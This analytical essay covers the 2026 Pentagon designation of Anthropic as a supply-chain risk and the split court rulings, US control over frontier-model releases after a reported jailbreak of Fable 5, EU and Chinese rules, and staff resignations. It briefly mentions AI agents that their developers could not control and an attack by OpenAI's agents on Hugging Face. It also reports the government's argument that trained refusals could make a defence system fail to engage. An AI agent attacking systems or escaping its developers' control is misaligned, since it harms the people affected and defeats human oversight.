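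At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced a cloud company with military customers to stop renting computers to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose this ban.

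Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. Anthropic received them on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

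| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Possible reach | The department's national security systems | The department's systems and, after a review by several agencies, civilian government |
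| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert acts. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Anthropic, however, had stated its terms openly. The department had also skipped the law's safeguards. Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any milder measures, although the law requires them to.

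She also found that the government had breached the constitution in two ways. It had denied Anthropic due process by labelling the company a security risk without first giving it a chance to respond. A hearing could have corrected a basic error in Michael's memorandum, where he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government dropped the claim. The government had also retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In the memorandum, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin struck down the designation under section 3252 and the wider bans, but left the department free to stop buying Claude.

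A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority found Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile intent, but thought section 4713 did not require it. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reports.

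Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because it closes a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under a broader reading, she warned, a contractor who enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must give in to the Secretary or risk being labeled a national security threat. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026).

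The majority is more convincing on how the two laws differ, since Congress wrote "any person" in one and "an adversary" in the other, but Henderson is more convincing on the consequences. National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off customers who do not pay could now count as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in its critical commentary *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a logistics contractor would count if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the court readily accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over checking Claude's uses system by system.

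### The same facts, read differently

The difference in wording explains the courts' disagreement over the statutes but not over speech. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. In the majority's view, the department had tolerated Anthropic's public campaigning on AI safety for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to such measures, because the same two limits had been in force for two years without complaint.

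Both courts relied on the fact that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic. Katsas thought this suggested that officials were not punishing the company for its opinions, while Lin thought it suggested that they did not believe the company was a saboteur. Both inferences could be right if the department mainly wanted Anthropic to accept its clause and used the designation to pressure it.

Michael's later comments fit that explanation. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". This helps the government answer the charge of retaliation, because it presents the dispute as one over terms, but it weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage. Michael also said the company ruled out battlefield management and weapons development,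 but the court record lists only the two exceptions.

The government had also changed its account of the danger. After it gave up the claim about mid-operation shutdowns, it argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude, and told Lin that this could happen whatever the contract said. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have made Anthropic a safer supplier.

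Katsas relied on a different danger, which does not depend on secrecy. Any refusals Anthropic has trained into a model remain once it is running, even though Anthropic can no longer reach it. That concern is reasonable in principle, though the evidence for it was thin. The government repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some requests in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use when talking to another supplier. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

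The courts also differed over process. Weeks before ruling against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit had held that the government should have given the company Hesai a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of advance notice because of urgency, noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute. Anthropic's offer to help switch suppliers makes the urgency less obvious, but a court has good reason to hesitate before second-guessing a military decision at the start of a war.

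On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The government had appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

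### Who should set the terms

The government's best argument is about who is accountable for a war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funds, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's executives. A clause allowing all lawful uses still leaves the military bound by the law but denies a supplier the right to add its own rules. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

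As an example, Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer under attack would not have time for such a call. Anthropic denies that it wanted any such role. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that it had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*. The clause would have ruled out objections to particular missions but left the two standing limits in place. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

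Anthropic's best argument is that declining to sell something to the military is different from commanding it. A supplier often knows better than the buyer where its product fails, and few people would want an engineer to certify a bridge she thought might collapse. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to ease the switch. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the court that a government that distrusts a model can choose not to do business with the company.

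This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is partly a technical question, and Anthropic has tested the model. But the company has no special authority on whether the law allows too much surveillance, which is a political question. It doesn't need that authority to refuse work it thinks is wrong, though, and its refusal would become a kind of veto only if the government had no other supplier.

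These arguments are largely compatible. The government can insist on its terms, Anthropic can decline them, and the two can stop dealing with each other. The arguments conflict over how far the government may go after that. The department's best reason for going beyond an ordinary refusal to buy is that contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so ending its own contract would not have removed the model. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with subcontractors. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

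None of this would justify Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Banning Claude from weapons software might protect a military system, but the order also covers unrelated sales to Anthropic, such as office furniture, and banning those could only punish the company.

### Rivals, contractors and supporting briefs

Competitors affected the outcome mainly by giving the Pentagon another supplier. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, so developers that signed afterwards presumably accepted some version of it. A developer can accept the clause and still train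 a model to refuse some requests, so the clause does not settle what the models will do in practice.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion were divided internally.

Contractors reacted before any court had decided what the orders meant. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and law firms suggested that military suppliers reconsider their ties to it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. A threat can therefore affect more work than the law covers, because a contractor with a lot of government business has little reason to test the limits. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove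 Anthropic's products entirely, since it is unclear whether the ban covers products that support military work indirectly, such as an accounting tool.

Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic at the main stage of the Washington case, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, a teachers' union, and groups as politically different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute.

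The briefs had more effect in California than in Washington. In California, Lin quoted technology trade associations on terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and AI workers on the danger to open professional debate. She treated both as evidence that the measures harmed people besides Anthropic. In April, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation. The court had many of the same arguments before it but refused, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company's finances, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

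Judges changed the outcome more than anyone else outside the two parties. Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the government-wide ban and the boycott, and the administration complied, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The D.C. Circuit then left the other designation in force, so Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not on the department's contracts, a split neither side had asked for.

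### Revenue and government work

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Instead, its total revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. Lin warned against concluding much from growth after March, because her injunction had suspended the measures. She was right about the boycott and the government-wide ban, which have never taken full effect. But the designation under section 4713 stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic grew while it was excluded from the department's contracts.

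The original agreement was also small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of what the company now earns at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic maintains that the exclusion cost it billions in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has put a figure on the loss. A fast-growing company can lose billions in potential sales, but that is much easier to bear than a fall in revenue.

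The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. In November, Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April, White House staff discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, had begun to deploy it. Michael explained this by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and repairing flaws.

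The government could therefore exclude Anthropic but could not get the terms it wanted. Both sides had good outside options, because the department could turn to OpenAI and Anthropic had more private demand than it could serve. If Anthropic had depended on military contracts, it might well have signed by the deadline. The government might have accepted the two exceptions, or carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, if it had had no other adequate supplier. Because the administration dropped that threat, no court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model without its restrictions.

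The designation may influence other developers more than it influenced Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, while the D.C. Circuit saw only a failed contract negotiation. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next developer to negotiate with the department will know that refusing a clause can cost it the business of military contractors as well as the department's, a loss that a smaller company than Anthropic may not be able to afford.

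## Who controls the release of frontier models

The US government began to decide who could use Anthropic's models while it was still in court over excluding the company from military work. In April 2026 Anthropic alone chose the first users of its most dangerous model. By July, according to news reports, the White House was approving such lists, although Congress had passed no law on the matter. Officials should win this kind of contest if states have the last word, and they should have to rely on the companies to find out what a model can do if developers' expertise is decisive. These predictions are compatible, and both largely came true in 2026.

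### Glasswing and Daybreak

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. OpenAI ran a similar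 programme called Daybreak.

This was structural power in Susan Strange's sense. Anthropic decided which companies could find the flaws in their own software first, and software firms it left out could not appeal. The launch partners included Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google, but both companies also maintain much of the world's software, which is enough to explain their inclusion. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

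### The executive order and the order of June 12

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

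An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for the review, and a still earlier one would have made it compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST, a federal standards agency, see major models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government's role in choosing the first customers was therefore a bigger change than its early access.

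A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters, to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Within hours, the company withdrew both versions from everyone.

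The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as put by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor flaws. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

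Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat the test. The company also says that the Commerce Department's AI testers found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government could probably have waited a few days for a fix. The most important disputed fact is therefore whether Anthropic had already refused one, as Sacks claims.

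On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials early access to future models, along with staff and computing power to test them. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

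The government thus gained firmer promises of the access that its own executive order had left voluntary. But it also had reason to settle, because a long ban, as Rozenshtein points out, could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having the power to block a model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that it should be able to block dangerous ones if third parties assessed the risk and the law guarded against political favouritism.

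### How an export rule can withdraw a product at home

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreigners, so it is odd that one stopped Americans from using an American product. The legal basis for the order is not public, but Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the regulations it administers under a 2018 export law. They cover both goods and "technology", which means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*.

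The department would normally have to publish a new rule and take comments on it. It can avoid the delay by sending a single company a letter saying that a particular product now needs a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that officials increasingly use these "is informed" letters, and sent them to Nvidia in 2025 about chip sales to China.

The order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A developer that checked every customer's nationality could have kept its domestic service running. Stricter identity checks would therefore make such orders less powerful domestically, with some loss of privacy for users.

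The legal argument is weaker for broader controls. It is strongest for controls on a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Users of Fable never receive the weights, which stay on servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. The government could perhaps treat dangerous answers, such as attack code, as controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the filters could not be trusted to stop such answers.

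Under the widest reading, any remote use of the model by a foreigner is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

### From one order to a customer list

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready when Fable became unavailable. On 24 June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would approve access "customer by customer". The request came from the White House's cyber and science offices. Stan (2026) describes it in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model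 before launch. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, and officials cleared a general release on 8 July.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from both developers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

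In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that none of the administration's steps created a licensing system by itself, but that together they amount to one. After June, every developer knew what could happen to a company that turned down a request. Conner worries about how a president could use this system. For instance, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the Democrats.

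Conner's reading is more convincing than the White House's, because a request is voluntary in practice only if a developer can safely refuse it. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The text of the executive order does support the White House's reading. No law requires a developer to take part, and Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the government could not lawfully impose compulsory licensing without authority from Congress. OpenAI may also have seen an advantage in cooperating, since it called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability".

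"Licensing" may be too generous a term for this process, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect an answer by some date and appeal against a refusal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found that about 100 organisations had approved access in early August, but that nobody had published how officials chose them. It was also unclear when the 30-day period began or what would happen when it ended. De Mooy accepts that the government should review such models before release, but wants it to publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and to let a model go ahead by default when the period ends.

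The administration finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. During the review, a developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The last condition could slow developers' own work, because they use their newest models to write code and do research. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists as unanswered whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Evidently it does not always do so, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

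At the end of September 2026, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed an accord that he called morally binding, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports. On 3 December his AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

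The accord covers how companies supervise themselves and does not change the release process. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments, and that no threshold defines a breach. Officials can therefore decide case by case whether to punish a company.

The government's power to stop a release has grown faster than its ability to judge one. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. In Mann's terms, the government used despotic power in June while its infrastructural power was still weak. The government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon and needed Anthropic to fix it.

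### The encryption precedent

Americans had fought over software exports before. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, so he sued. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

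According to the news outlet SAN, Bernstein's case ended less cleanly than its reputation suggests. He largely won, but without a final ruling from an appeals court. In November 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far lighter controls. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that the limits on publishing were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing, and the case later ended on a technicality.

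His case applies most clearly to publishing research or source code, which people read and discuss. Whether it covers weights is much less certain. Rozenshtein sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically, because they are closer to a working machine than to an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The precedent applies least clearly to the June order, because Anthropic was selling access to a program on its own servers, not trying to publish anything.

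Bernstein's case would therefore be most useful to developers who publish their weights, but the secret framework already exempts them. Users of a closed model might have a better argument of their own, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. A company that lost access to Anthropic's models sued over the June order, but argued only about what export law covers.

The 1990s may be a better guide to tactics. In both disputes the government relaxed its demands before a higher court could set a lasting limit on them. That can suit a company that wants to resume business, but it leaves officials free to renew their demands.

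### Who objected, and what it changed

At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director about the June order, The National reports. Security specialists had a practical reason to object, because withdrawing Fable also took a tool away from people who repair software. Anthropic said on the day of the order that defenders used the ability in question every day. John Coleman, of the free-speech group FIRE, complained that nobody knew what factors officials used to decide who could have a model.

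Some objections came from Trump's own side. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, called the new policy "increasingly draconian and opaque". Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that the country was abandoning its strategy of innovation and exports "at our peril".

The developers were quieter. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). One adviser to major developers described them as "walking on eggshells". This is some evidence that the June order influenced companies it did not mention.

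The protests may have hastened the return of Fable and the release of GPT-5.6, which both came within weeks. But Anthropic and Lutnick both attributed Fable's return to their joint work on it, and OpenAI had always said its preview would be short. Critics who feared for American competitiveness would have wanted the exemption for open models, but there is no sign that their criticism led to it. Critics of the secrecy have made no progress. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

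### Release rules in Europe and China

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

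Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can act after release. Its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the US framework, the Act does not exempt models with systemic risk when their weights are public.

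A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross the European computing threshold, but the American threshold is secret. De Mooy warns, however, that the amount of computing is only a rough screen. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and further training that uses little computing can make a model more dangerous without taking it above the threshold. A classified test of what a model can do could be more accurate. The government could combine the two approaches by publishing a threshold for review and keeping the test questions secret.

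China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop models without offering them to that public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, the company needs the regulator's acceptance before it launches. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values".

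The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that American vetting could come to resemble China's, because a government that controls whether a company can earn revenue from a model can demand changes to what the model says. At present, Chinese officials examine what a service tells the public, while American officials are concerned mainly with hacking. But as long as the American criteria are secret, outsiders cannot check that this remains true.

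### What one government cannot reach

If Anthropic's tests are right, removing Fable did not make the abilities that had alarmed officials unavailable, because Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have shut Kimi down everywhere. Chinese developers have made a strategy of publishing their weights, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and once people have downloaded a model they can run it without the developer's consent. The US framework's exemption for open models partly reflects this. The exemption also gives developers who want to avoid review a reason to publish their weights, even though publication is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

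The Chinese government may soon restrict such publication. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Companies must already register any transfer of these technologies abroad, including licensing them to foreigners. Officials have not yet decided what counts as exporting a model, but an open licence that anyone in the world can accept might qualify. In that case the Chinese government could limit the spread of Chinese models in a way that the US government cannot.

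Developers can also lose control of a closed model's abilities through *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic suspects some of its customers of doing this. Restricting access makes distillation harder, because the rival has to put many questions to the model, but it doesn't stop the rival from using answers it has already collected. A staggered release may therefore give American developers a lead of some weeks, but distillation can start as soon as a model goes on general sale.

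The United States has more control over the chips that train rival models. Chinese companies had been avoiding its export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. For example, the White House has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to export advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that may supply computing power to Chinese companies. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face additional requirements.

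In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that the rule also rests on a new claim of legal power. In the mid-2000s the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded that it could not require licences for computing power supplied overseas. Like the June order, the rule applies export law to something foreigners use remotely, and the administration acted both times without waiting for Congress to finish the remote access bill. Fedasiuk welcomes the rule but thinks its effect will depend on enforcement. Inspectors would have to find out who is really renting machines in several countries, some of which, like Brazil, have looser rules on disclosing who is behind a business. Even perfect enforcement would only slow the training of future Chinese models, since those already published need far less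 computing power to run.

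## What workers, voters, litigants and local authorities have changed

National governments can order a developer to withdraw a model, but they rarely decide whether a school may use it or whether a county accepts the data centre that runs it. Workers, voters, litigants, and local and state authorities make or influence many of those decisions. In 2026, some of these groups changed what developers could build or sell, while others drew a great deal of attention to AI but had little measurable effect.

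### Resignations and open letters

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days. His post drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, Axios reported, so it was hard to dismiss him as someone protecting an investment.

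Earlier resignations had drawn less attention. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to put ads in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left with a warning that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. By September, the public had been reading all summer about AI agents that their developers could not control.

Coxon's warning was general, but Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, made specific demands. According to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), he wanted companies to disclose how close they were to AI that improves itself, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum standards and let outsiders check that they did. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes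 every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

The companies promised part of this in December, when they agreed on external audits with the Trump administration. The resignations may have helped, since Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown three days after Coxon's post and the heads of three rivals agreed the same day. But the companies also had to answer for the summer's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The promised audits also do not yet affect who can use a model or what they can use it for.

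On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked employees of frontier AI companies who prioritize safety to take a more drastic step and quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. He offers an alternative employer, his non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

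Resignations would slow a developer only if the people who left were hard to replace, or if many left together. Anthropic is hiring so fast that it can usually replace a single researcher. Only the most cautious staff might leave, and those who remained might object less. Coxon described colleagues who thought the race would happen anyway and focused on making their own work as safe as possible. This is close to Mann's organisational outflanking, because people who share a worry have no way to act on it together.

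Open letters are even harder to connect to a result. In July 2026, one letter called for control over the pace of AI development and another defended models with public weights, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The security experts' letter on Fable 5 came before the model's return, but a safeguard was also repaired before then, so the letter may not have been the cause.

### Are AI workers a political force?

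In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that the people who build AI have more power than they use. Powerful companies add to national strength, so states often have reasons to rely on them instead of restraining them, and regulation will therefore leave gaps. AI researchers and engineers could fill some of these gaps because they shape how the systems work, have scarce skills and can change jobs easily. Reis therefore counts them as actors in world politics, and quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that an agent is powerful if he "affects others more than they affect him".

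By that standard, Reis's two main examples lead to opposite conclusions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Later, Google and Amazon workers wrote an anonymous letter against a cloud contract with Israel. Google kept the contract, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests in its offices. The following year it withdrew its promise about weapons.

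Even the successful protest changed only what Google did. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the military lost nothing. The timing also helped Google's employees, because AI specialists were very scarce and the contract was small for the company. By 2024, technology companies had cut many jobs and were competing hard for government cloud work.

Reis concedes that resistance seems to have weakened, and proposes that researchers and AI workers design tools together to help the workers reflect on the politics of what they build. Reflection might lead more workers to object. It would not have helped the Google employees who lost their jobs, because they already objected but were too few to deter the company from firing them.

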